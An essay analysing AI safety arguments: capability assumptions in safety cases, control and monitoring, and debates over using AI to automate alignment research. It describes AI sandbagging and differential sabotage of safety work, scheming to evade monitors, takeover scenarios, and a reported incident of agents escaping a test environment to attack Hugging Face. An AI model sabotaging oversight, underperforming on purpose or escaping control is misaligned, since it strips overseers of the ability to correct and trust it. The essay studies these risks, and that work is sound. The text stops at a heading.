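# Different assumptions about AI ability in the threat and defence halves of safety arguments

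## What safety arguments assume about AI ability

Most arguments about misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend, have two halves. The threat half covers the harm an AI could do if it tried, and the defence half covers what people, institutions and other AIs could do to prevent it. Both halves rest on capability assumptions, which are claims about what an AI can do at a given task, at a given date and with a given level of access. These assumptions often differ a great deal between the two halves, and the difference can favour either the threat or the defence.

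A pessimist might argue that within a few years an AI will understand people and computer systems well enough to hide its aims, behave well in every test and wait for a moment when it can seize control. The pessimist might add that developers cannot rely on other AIs to catch it, because those AIs will miss the signs or fall for the same tricks. This argument assumes that AI will be very good at deception but poor at overseeing other AIs.

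An optimist might argue that the AIs of the next few years will plot clumsily and that monitoring will expose them, so developers can use them for alignment research, the study of how to give an AI the aims its developers intend. The optimist also expects these AIs to do the research well enough to make their more powerful successors safe, and so assumes that they will be bad at scheming but good at research.

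Both sketches resemble published arguments. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised a takeover scenario in which one AI gains vast powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. On the optimistic side, the research blog of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a plan in 2025 for early AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). The plan assumes that if such a system were misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal the problem in time.

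Neither sketch contradicts itself, because telling lies and catching liars are different skills, and plenty of people have one without the other. But each argument needs a reason why the two abilities would differ, and authors do not always give one.

Scheming means strategically pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Oversight means checking an AI's outputs and conduct, whether by people or other AIs. Elicitation means getting an AI to perform a task as well as it can. It can fail because developers prompt or train the AI badly, or because the AI is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. A trusted model is an AI that its developers judge unlikely to scheme, often because it is weaker than their newest one. Elicitation matters more to the defence half than to the threat half, because developers who want an AI's help have to draw out its ability, while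 a schemer uses its own ability for its own ends.

### Four kinds of safety case

Assumptions about AI ability are easiest to see in safety cases, because someone has had to write them down. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a given AI is safe in a given use. The format comes from older safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on the foundations of safety cases, describes its growing role in the safety policies of leading AI developers. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer could use into four kinds and illustrated them with a robber, who stands for the AI, and a diamond, whose theft stands for a catastrophe.

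| Kind of argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the argument assumes about ability |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The AI might manage it if free, but cannot get past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The AI may be fully able to cause a catastrophe; its safety lies in how it behaves |
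| Deference | The head of the security service vouches for it | AI advisers judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers do |

An inability argument starts with a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. The red team lists ways the AI, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. It then designs harmless stand-in tasks that anyone causing a catastrophe in those ways would have to be able to do, such as opening an account on an online labour market without help. Developers train the AI on human demonstrations of the tasks. If it still fails, they infer that it cannot cause those catastrophes either.

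The inference depends on elicitation. Clymer and colleagues list several ways the training could fail to bring out an ability the AI has. There might be too few demonstrations, the demonstrations might leave out a route to success, or an advanced AI might resist the training on purpose. The last possibility adds a second capability assumption to the argument, because developers must already believe that an AI cannot fake failure under training before they can conclude that it cannot do harm.

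Control arguments use the same method but add the safeguards. In one set-up that Clymer and colleagues describe, a "watchdog" model monitors an agent. The developers assume that the agent and its users are pursuing their best available plan for a catastrophe, and that the watchdog is reliable. They make the first assumption as a precaution and do not have to believe that the agent is hostile. But they must believe that the watchdog is reliable, and that belief needs a trustworthiness argument of its own.

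Growing AI ability affects the four kinds of argument differently. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong but hard to extend to powerful systems. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough online to keep copying itself. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) raises a similar problem for control arguments, which treat the red team's best attack as an upper limit on what the AI could do. That assumption becomes hard to defend once the AI is about as good as human experts. Deference arguments require high ability from the start, because a weak AI's advice would not be useful.

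A developer may combine these kinds of argument, and many make a better case by doing so. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through one case that had moved from inability towards control, and finds that many objections that would defeat an inability argument on its own weakened this case much less. Some combinations need more care. Suppose a developer argues that a model is too weak to deceive its monitors, and also that it is a good enough judge to certify its successor. The first claim relies on low ability and the second on high ability. Both can be true only if deceiving monitors takes something that judging successors does not.

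### A test for consistency

When the two halves of an argument seem to describe different AIs, the simplest explanation is that they do. The first step of the test is therefore to check whether both halves concern the same model, at the same date, with the same access and effort. If they do, the difference must have another explanation.

The model and date that each half assumes are the easiest to check. An argument that compares the AI of 2030 with the defences of 2026 fails because defenders in 2030 will have newer tools too. If an argument pairs a developer's newest model with an older overseer, it needs a reason why nobody can use the newest model for oversight.

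The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an AI's capabilities, its propensity to use them against people's intentions, and the environment in which it operates. Discussions of "powerful AI" often conflate these. An AI that can rent cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model. If the threat half of a safety argument gives the AI internet access and the defence half isolates it, the halves assume different access but may assume exactly the same ability.

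Effort is the item most often overlooked. Clymer and colleagues observe that an AI that does its ordinary work better than any person could might still fail to out-plan a red team, because it cannot spend all its computing power on planning an escape. Effort can also differ in the other direction, if an AI puts less effort into the tasks its developers set than into its own.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a useful case for the test. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, the report covers two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", as they stood on July 15, 2026. Its central claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the mechanisms that would reveal their misconduct. Elsewhere it considers how close the company's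 models are to substituting for its research staff. Both parts concern the same models, on the same date, working inside the company, so a real difference in assumed ability remains.

Covert sabotage is plausibly harder than useful research, which could justify assuming different levels of ability for each. A researcher can make mistakes and correct them in the open, while a covert saboteur has to avoid leaving traces on any monitor. Supporting this argument requires evidence about the two tasks. General impressions of the models' ability are not enough, and even those are getting harder to form. The Axios article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability.

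The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon applied a similar test to the argument that superintelligent AI threatens human existence, and found that it used the word "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that such an AI would escape human control concerned general intelligence. The premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goals concerned instrumental intelligence, roughly the skill of finding means to a given end. Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Whoever is right, it is sound to identify the ability each premise needs and then check whether one ability can serve for both.

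### Six possible explanations

Where a difference survives the test, at least six things could account for it.

1. The AI is able to help but unwilling. It would sandbag on safety work while using its full ability for its own ends.
2. The two tasks differ in difficulty. Hiding a flaw in a large program, for instance, may be easier than finding one.
3. Developers trust only older, weaker models. The overseer then really is less able than the AI it oversees.
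4. Defenders have less computing power, or adopt the tools later. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* points out that AI companies assign only a small share of their human researchers to alignment, and may well divide their AI labour the same way.
5. One side needs only one success. A defender may have to stop every attack, while an attacker has to get through once.
6. The assumption is deliberately cautious. An engineer who designs a bridge for an impossible load is not predicting that load, and a safety researcher may likewise overstate an attacker's ability on purpose.

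Not all of these explanations concern ability. If the AI is unwilling, or the author is being cautious, both halves may assume exactly the same abilities. A shortage of computing power or a slow roll-out is a fact about institutions, which could in principle change it. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an example of slow adoption in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion of Buterin's post. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the psychosis that chatbots had induced. One missing product proves little about defence in general, but it shows that a tool can be technically within reach and still not exist when people need it.

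A single success can also be enough for the defender. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, that monitors could see many of them, and that catching one would probably be enough for the company to act. The attacker then has to avoid detection every time. Which side benefits depends on whether a single successful attack does irreversible damage and whether a single detection leads to an effective response.

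The explanations also differ in how easy they are to check. Researchers can measure whether planting flaws is easier than finding them. Unwillingness is harder to establish, because an AI that hides an ability may produce the same poor work as an AI that lacks it, and better elicitation is the main way to tell them apart. A paper that appeals to unwillingness whenever AI turns out to be unhelpful explains little unless it states what evidence would count against that explanation.

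### Two thresholds on one scale

In a simple model of the disagreement between the pessimist and the optimist, an AI's ability is a number from 0 to 100. The model has two thresholds: the ability the AI needs to give important help with safety, and the ability it needs to defeat the safeguards around it. These thresholds can come in three orders. The numbers here are made up.

| Needed to help | Needed to defeat safeguards | AI at 50 | AI at 70 | AI at 90 |
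|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | Can do neither | Can help, cannot defeat them | Can do both |
| 70 | 70 | Can do neither | Can do both | Can do both |
| 80 | 60 | Can do neither | Can defeat them, cannot help | Can do both |

If the help threshold is 60 and the defeat threshold is 80, there is a window between them in which AI can give the help needed but cannot defeat the safeguards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this window the "sweet spot" in his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. If both thresholds are 70, there is no window, and AI becomes dangerous as soon as it becomes useful. If the defeat threshold is 60 and the help threshold is 80, developers must pass through a range in which their AIs could defeat the safeguards but could not yet do the safety work.

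If the threshold for help comes first, the optimist in the opening arguments can accurately describe an AI at 70 as a poor schemer and a good researcher. If the threshold for defeat comes first, the pessimist can accurately describe it as a superb deceiver and a poor overseer. Each argument can be consistent, and the two can agree that the AI stands at 70. They disagree about the order of the thresholds, and a general claim that AI is strong or weak does not bear on that order.

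Even a real window may be hard to use. If AI gains 2 points a month, it takes ten months to go from 60, where it helps enough with safety work, to 80, where it can defeat the safeguards. If its help strengthens the safeguards enough to raise the defeat threshold by 1 point a month, the AI takes twenty months to reach the threshold, and if the threshold rises by 2 points a month, the AI never reaches it. Poor elicitation shrinks the window. If developers can get safety work out of an AI only at a level 15 points below its true ability, while a scheming AI would use all of its ability, the AI must reach 75 before it helps enough, and the window shrinks from 20 points to 5. If tests of ability can also be off by 5 points in either direction, developers can be sure they are inside the original 20-point window only when the reading is between 65 and 75.

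The thresholds also depend on what people do. In the reversed order, safeguards that raised the defeat threshold from 60 to 90 would open a window between 80 and 90. So any claim about whether a window exists is a claim about particular safeguards.

A single scale is a simplification. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay called it an obvious one, though reasonable in a toy model, and Carlsmith grants that different kinds of safety work might have different windows. Help in negotiating agreements, for example, might arrive before help with alignment research. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current systems as "jagged", excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easier ones. If the model had two scales, useful help might take 60 points of research skill, while defeating the safeguards might take 80 points of skill at deception. Two AIs with the same average score could then pose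 very different risks, since one with 75 for research and 50 for deception could help but not break out, while one with 45 for research and 80 for deception could break out but not help.

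## The plan to have AI solve alignment, and the objection that such an AI could already rebel

Human researchers may not solve alignment before AI becomes dangerous, so some of them hope to have AI do most of the research. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, proposed this in 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. A minimal viable product is the simplest version that customers can use. Leike's equivalent was an AI aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AIs. Neither this AI nor its builders would have to solve the whole alignment problem.

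Leike did not think the system had to be smarter than the best human experts. Alignment research had more promising projects than people, and an automated researcher would let an organisation make more progress by using more computing power. Machines also work faster than people and can try many things in parallel. Because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one, a model that produced a million proposals could be worth running even if nearly all of them were poor. The system would not need access to the open internet, and it would not have to reveal everything it knew, as long as what it did reveal was sometimes helpful.

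All of this relies on people being able to recognise good alignment research. Leike argued that if they cannot do so even with AI assistance, they cannot recognise good human proposals either, so the traditional route fails too. But the two cases differ, as Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. That evidence may be missing with an AI, and a reviewer who catches honest mistakes can still miss one that was hidden deliberately.

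OpenAI took up the plan a year later in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team under Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It would use other AIs to help judge the researcher's work in training, search the researcher's behaviour and internal workings for problems, and test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them. It would then run the automated researcher on a vast scale to align superintelligence step by step.

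A footnote to the announcement lists assumptions behind current methods that could fail as AI improves, including that models are unable to detect and undermine supervision during training. That assumption is awkward for an AI that does alignment research, because much of alignment research is about supervising AIs. The AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) described the first step as building a "trustworthy" human-level researcher, and most of the later dispute is about whether anyone could build one.

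The Superalignment team has since collapsed, and Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, but the plan continues. In September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but conceded that it did not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement by aligned AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defensive systems. Kahn called this circular. It is circular only if the AIs that could build the defences are the same ones people need defending against, which depends on whether there is a window in which AIs can do this work but cannot yet rebel.

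### Why top-human ability might be enough

Carlsmith defines an "alignment MVP" as AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could work out how to build it themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP, which would help with the rest.

If people can manage the humans-only route, they can also build an alignment MVP, because an aligned superintelligence would itself count as one, and weaker systems probably would too. The MVP route could also work where the humans-only route fails, since people might be able to align an AI at about their own level even if they can't align a superintelligence. Carlsmith adds that everyone already takes a similar route for granted in capability research, where nobody expects human engineers to build superintelligence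 unaided.

The argument establishes that an MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, but not that it is much easier. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, since superintelligence would bring problems of its own, but he acknowledges that nearly all the difficulty might already arise with an AI at the level of a top human researcher. In that case, building an MVP first would avoid little of the difficulty.

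An AI with the ability of a top human expert could also do far more work than the expert. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from an organisation that studies how to use AIs that may be misaligned, suggests that AIs no cleverer than top experts might run more than 30 times as fast as humans. At that speed, one copy would do two and a half years of work in a month, and a company could run many thousands of copies. Supporters of the plan count on this speed and scale. AIs planning to seize control would benefit from both, so anyone who includes speed and scale in the defence half of an argument has to include them in the threat half too.

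### From solving alignment to rebellion

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reject the plan in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that a merely human-level AI would honestly report that it could not solve the problem either, and that developers would need one that surpassed humanity's geniuses. Their online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, argues that such ability is needed because serious attempts at a solution tend to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. It adds that an AI that could supply that understanding would also be smart enough to be strategic and deceptive.

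Yudkowsky and Soares add that people could not tell a correct solution from a mistaken one, or an honest solution from a trap. Developers could send each plan back until they found no more flaws in it, but this might only teach the AI to write plans too complicated for them to find the flaws. Spotting a bad plan also would not enable them to make the AI produce good ones.

Joe Rogero (2025) starts from a lower level of ability in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*. He discusses a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research about AIs that outdo top human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy without necessarily being vastly superhuman.

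1. Any instructions that people give such an AI will contain conflicts and ambiguities. It cannot ask about each of them, so it must be good at reconciling competing aims.
2. Its work consists of thinking, for what amounts to years, about what motivates AIs and what those motives lead to.
3. An AI with this skill and this job will examine its own motives and discover that they differ from what its developers want.
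4. It will then ask why it should help them.
5. Its competence, together with the speed and ubiquity of modern AI, might be enough to take over the world.

This argument assumes the AI has the same ability in the threat and defence halves. Anyone who expects an AI to understand other AIs' motives but overlook its own has to explain the difference. AI 2027 perhaps makes this assumption about its Agent-3. Such a blind spot is possible, since many human psychologists have one, but a plan that needs it to last through years of research is fragile.

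The weaker steps are the third and the last. The third assumes that the AI's motives differ from its developers' wishes, which is a claim about training. The last assumes that an AI that wants to rebel is able to, which depends on what could stop it.

### No window, a narrow window or a short one

Critics of the plan often conflate three claims that call for different responses. Rogero separates them at the end of his post by asking whether a sweet spot exists, whether developers could hit it with current or near-future methods, and whether they would overshoot it.

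Carlsmith's sweet spot requires AI to become useful for safety before it can defeat the safeguards, and Rogero doubts that this will happen. In a follow-up three days later, Rogero estimated a chance of about 70% that any amount of cognitive power that is enough to solve alignment is also enough to defeat humanity, whether it is spread over ten thousand AIs or a hundred thousand. If he is right, developers gain nothing by pausing once AI is useful enough, and would have to stop earlier.

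The plan's chances depend heavily on how hard alignment is. A commenter on Rogero's first post compared the problem to an excavation. If the ground is all sand, a large crew of average workers can dig it out. If there is bedrock under the sand, the crew will clear the top layer and then get stuck until someone makes a genius-level breakthrough. The more bedrock there is, the more ability an AI needs to be of real help, and the narrower the range of ability in which it could help but not yet rebel. Nobody knows how deep the sand goes, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument assumes that the bedrock is close to the surface.

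A critic can accept that the window exists but think it is too narrow. Rogero quotes a colleague who calls it a small target that current tools could not hit safely. Developers have only rough control over which abilities emerge from training, and they learn what a model can do by testing it afterwards. But countermeasures can widen the window, and AI can help build them. Carlsmith's examples include using AIs to prove that large amounts of software are secure, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself to outside computers, and using them to build tools that detect attempts to manipulate people.

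Whether developers would pass through the window too fast depends on their conduct. Carlsmith suggests that if society can slow AI down only for a limited time, it should consider doing so inside the window, when AI can help most during the extra time. He concedes that people are right to be sceptical of developers who race to the brink and promise to brake at the last second. Leike is more hopeful. Progress has come through many successive models, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him arguing that developers can "evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models".

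Small steps help only if developers have time to learn from each one. OpenAI's schedule leaves 18 months between the research intern and the automated researcher, and the window, if there is one, may fall in that period. In the blog post that Kahn describes, Pachocki said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. His comments support the worry about speed, but also suggest that companies can choose their pace.

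### Getting work from an AI that knows it is misaligned

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that Rogero was arguing against an assumption Shlegeris does not make, namely that misaligned AIs used for alignment research would not know they are misaligned. Shlegeris imagines that people can get useful work out of them even if they do know.

If Shlegeris is right, the plan can still work after the AI discovers, in Rogero's third step, that its aims differ from its developers'. The AI may still have no better option than to do the work, because people check its output and block its ways out. Rogero answered that he suspected any AI smart enough to solve alignment would also be smart enough to escape such control, and said he would not go into detail until he had studied the subject further. His post therefore makes a fair case that the AI would discover the difference, but hardly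 argues that it would manage to escape.

Carlsmith says that for the plan to work, people would need evaluation good enough to confirm that the AI's work was of top-human quality and free of sabotage, a way to stop the AI from sandbagging, and safeguards against its other dangerous options, such as copying itself elsewhere or manipulating staff. He finds the prospect scary and thinks developers who see themselves heading there should first look for another plan. If they go ahead, he wants them to stop once the research allows them to rule out scheming in later AIs. He is more hopeful about research that experiments can test than about conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it.

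Greenblatt concedes that AIs too weak to rebel could not do all safety work, because a group of AIs that had been handed everything would be able to seize power almost by definition. He expects controlled AIs to do a good deal of helpful labour short of full automation. Rogero agrees that AIs this weak could not fully automate the work, but he also thinks AIs cannot make meaningful progress on alignment without a catastrophically dangerous level of competence. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs could add greatly to the human effort to align the AIs that later do this work.

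### Handing safety work over to AIs

Carlsmith calls the range of capability past the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. An alignment MVP need not be in that zone. Human supervisors could still check its work and step in when something looked wrong, and in principle they could do so even if it were somewhat superhuman at research. In a full hand-over, by contrast, people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound.

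Greenblatt's case for eventually handing safety work over to AIs depends on their motives. He asked why Rogero assumed they would have misaligned aims. Rogero replied that this was "baked into the premise", since people who could build a powerful AI without misaligned aims would not need it to solve alignment for them. Greenblatt answered that it might be much easier to align an AI only just capable enough to take over safety work than to align a wildly superhuman one, so people could succeed at the easier task and still need help with the harder one.

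Greenblatt has the stronger argument on this point. Rogero's reply works only if aligning the helper is as hard as aligning the superintelligence, which is the matter in dispute. Rogero did go on to argue that it is, saying that the fundamental problem is that nobody knows how to engineer specific aims into any AI, weak or strong.

The two then found they meant different things by alignment. Rogero meant an AI that thoroughly shares human values and would keep them on reflection. Greenblatt meant an AI that robustly pursues the intended aims in practice while it does safety research and manages the situation, which includes accepting correction and not scheming. In his follow-up, Rogero denied that such partial success makes much difference. He argued that an AI whose aims conflict at all with its developers' can get more of what it wants by seizing power, so the outcome depends on whether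 it is able to seize it.

This does not always follow. Employees rarely share all their employer's aims, yet most do not embezzle whenever they could get away with it, because honesty and loyalty also limit what they are willing to do. It is an open question whether training can give an AI similar dispositions that hold when the stakes are high. Carlsmith supports optimism with the analogy that a person can be quite confident, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, that Bob will not stab anyone. But that confidence draws on long experience of what people do with knives, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs that have the option of taking power.

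Redwood Research's hand-over plan is designed to require as little trust in AIs as possible. Developers would defer to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research and strategy, because weaker AIs are less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and less able to seize control. People could keep some tasks, such as strategic decisions, until later AIs could handle them. The first AIs would need to be good enough that each generation leaves the next better aligned and with better judgement. Redwood Research calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach.

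In *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor described a chain in which each AI aligns a more capable one, and doubted that developers could align the first AI able to start it. Small errors might also build up along the chain. Another contributor compared a slight misalignment to an archer's error in aim, which hardly matters at a few feet but makes the arrow miss at a hundred yards.

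The chance that alignment survives many generations of AI depends on whether later AIs can correct earlier mistakes. Suppose each generation has a 98% chance of passing its alignment on intact, independently of the others. The chance that alignment has survived is about 82% after 10 generations and just under half after 35. If each generation instead halves the risk of failure at the next step, starting from 2%, the total risk never reaches 4%, however many generations follow. Proponents of the basin idea hope that the real process is more like the second case, at least once it has begun well.

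Redwood Research estimates that, given a good start, AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over rival projects, perhaps a month. Rogero would object to the assumption of a good start, and the estimate does not answer him because Redwood Research mostly sets scheming aside in the plan and assumes that the first AIs to take over the work are not schemers.

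### Whether an AI could take over but fail at alignment research

One of Carlsmith's arguments challenges pessimists. He expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. After a takeover, it would probably have to solve the alignment problem itself, since it would want its more powerful successors to keep its aims. So if a loss of control occurs, somebody probably had AIs able to do this research for at least some time beforehand, and the failure was in not getting it from them safely.

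For some takeover scenarios this seems right. In one that Rogero imagines, AIs defeat humanity by sneaking inscrutable changes into their successor models. An AI that could make such changes serve its own aims would know how to shape another AI's goals, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to learn. Rogero is consistent, because he grants the AI this ability and denies that people could use it safely. A critic would contradict himself if he said that AIs would secretly align their successors to themselves but could not understand alignment.

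As a general argument, it has gaps. A rogue AI would need to align its successors only eventually, so it could seize control first, run more copies of itself without changing them, and take its time over the alignment research. It might also gain control through skills that have little to do with alignment, such as hacking or persuasion.

Greenblatt raised this possibility in the "homework" discussion, after another contributor called it trivially true that any truly dangerous AI is intelligent enough to solve alignment. He pointed out that some people argue AIs will be wildly superhuman at skills like persuasion before they reach human level at safety research. He noted the amusing consequence that AIs might take over the world and then have to employ human researchers to solve the AIs' own alignment problem. He does not expect this himself. He thinks that, on the default path, AIs that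 pose an existential danger will very likely also be capable of being very useful, although misalignment might make them hard to use.

He also considered the opposite view, held by some pessimists, that by the time AIs become useful for safety, they will already be dangerous far beyond human level. If so, he argued, there must be earlier AIs that are somewhat dangerous but not yet very useful, since abilities usually grow gradually, and people should be able to observe them.

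The evidence from September 2026 gives the pessimists some support. According to Kahn, OpenAI had just begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and Pachocki described AI as already superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. OpenAI's research agents still relied on people. More than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level research planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers gave them. AI was therefore much better at one dangerous skill than at running a research programme. Taking control of the world would require more than breaking into computers, however. An AI would also need to plan over long periods, much as a lead researcher does. The more a takeover depends on such planning, the stronger Carlsmith's argument becomes.

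### Inability, unwillingness and poor evaluation

An AI that could do the research might still fail to help. Carlsmith groups the main objections to using AI for safety into evaluation failures, differential sabotage and dangerous rogue options. Only the last is about what the AI could do against people, and it amounts to the claim that any AI able to do alignment research would also be able to rebel.

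Evaluation failures can happen with an AI that has no hidden aims. It may flatter the biases of the people who judge its work, cheat on the tests they set, or produce work they cannot assess. Developers then cannot train it to do good research, because they cannot reliably tell which research to reward. The AI has the ability in the sense that a different prompt or a little more training would bring it out, but its developers do not know which prompt or what training. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies need to solve much the same problem to automate biology or business strategy. But while a company can try again after a flaw in capability research ruins a training run, it may not get that chance after a flaw in a safety case.

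Carlsmith worries about differential sabotage, in which an AI seeking power would sabotage or withhold safety work more than other work because it would not want people to succeed at making AI safe. Such an AI might write excellent code for training its successor and mediocre code for detecting lies, even though it was equally good at both. A pessimist who gives this reason can consistently describe a single AI as brilliant at deception and useless as an overseer, because it would be unwilling to oversee well rather than unable to.

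The explanation requires the AI to have long-term aims that conflict with its developers', recognise which tasks threaten those aims, and underperform on them without being caught. Carlsmith discusses the hypothesis that AIs cannot sandbag on tasks whose results people can check, because training them against those checks would bring out their ability. If that is true, sabotage is a serious problem mainly where evaluation is already weak. Developers could then still get a great deal of experimental safety research from an unwilling AI, and use some of it to improve their evaluation methods.

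Carlsmith also doubts that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research would be schemers by default. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and he reasoned that if AIs capable of such research arrived soon, developers would probably have trained them in similar ways. He also thought an AI could contribute to a field with a long-term goal without pursuing one itself. Later events have made this view harder to rely on. Weeks before OpenAI's September posts, a swarm of the company's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack does not establish that the agents had lasting hidden aims, but Pachocki also wrote that developers can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning, one of their main ways of checking its intentions, because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or do without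 it on some complex tasks.

Researchers could test whether sabotage or poor evaluation is the problem by comparing AIs' performance across fields. If the problem is poor evaluation, AIs should do poorly in every field where good work is hard to recognise, including philosophy and long-range forecasting. If it is sabotage, they should do worse on safety research than on other work that is equally hard to check. A careful schemer could hide this difference by underperforming in the other fields too, but it would then look less capable overall, and its developers might give it less responsibility.

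## The claim that AI will speed up capability research more than alignment research

Even an AI that neither rebels nor sabotages its work could cause alignment research to fall behind by speeding up capability research more. Capability research is the work of making AI more able, and AI companies already use AI for much of it. The worry is that AI labour will increase abilities quickly while alignment research still depends on the thinking of a small number of people. The argument assumes that an AI will be good enough at research to build its own successor but not to help make that successor safe.

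AI might speed up capability research more than alignment research, because the two could differ in ways that affect how much AI can help. Experiments published in 2026 give some evidence about how they differ.

### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a contest between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, people use the AI they can safely run to improve their methods of making AI safe, their estimates of risk and their ability to slow development. Those improvements let them safely run more capable AI, which can do more safety work.

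The safety loop can keep up either by raising the level of AI ability that people can handle as fast as the capability loop raises the level that exists, or by holding the capability loop back. Holding it back also partly stalls the safety loop, which then has no better AI to draw on.

Carlsmith expects that if alignment research cannot use AI labour on a scale comparable to capability research, people will quickly end up with systems they cannot control, unless alignment proves fairly easy or society slows AI down a great deal. His practical worries include "uneven capability arrival", meaning that the abilities needed for safety work arrive much later than those needed to automate capability research. Arguments that alignment will fall behind often mix this claim about what AI can do with the separate worry that companies will assign too little of their AI labour to safety, which a change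 of budget could fix.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith's later essay on automating alignment research gives a reason to expect AI's research abilities to arrive unevenly. It sorts research by how people judge its quality.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Metric-driven ("number go up") | They check whether a precise measure improved | Reducing how often a model flatters users or cheats on tests |
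| Ordinary science | They compare ideas with experiments and predictions, or check the mathematics | Finding out whether training a model on insecure code makes it misaligned in other ways |
| Conceptual | They think and argue about it, with no result to check in time | Working out how an AI might go wrong, or whether a safety case holds |

The classification depends on how people can check the work and has little to do with how much imagination it takes. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as ordinary science here because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Questions can also move between the rows. Researchers once discussed deceptive AI almost entirely in theory, but now they can run experiments on it.

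Capability research involves a lot of metric-driven work and a fair amount of ordinary science. Alignment research also involves some metric-driven work and plenty of ordinary science, but Carlsmith thinks an important part of it is conceptual. People have a good record of judging science but a much weaker one of judging philosophy or predictions about the far future, where experts disagree for generations. If developers must recognise good work to train an AI to produce it, conceptual work should be the hardest to automate.

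Carlsmith still expects the experimental side of alignment research to be about as easy to automate as biology or physics, and in some respects easier. A researcher can look inside a model, change it and rerun it at computer speed, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capability experiments.

Carlsmith also argues that experimental work can help with conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other specialities, who could not judge such work on their own, could then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help. If a method of working with the AI reliably leads them to the right answers, that is some reason to trust the method in fields where nobody has the answers. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could build a top-level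 automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances. But he grants that any safety case for it would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

If he is right, AIs should already do well at alignment problems that come with a score.

### Nine agents and a problem with a score

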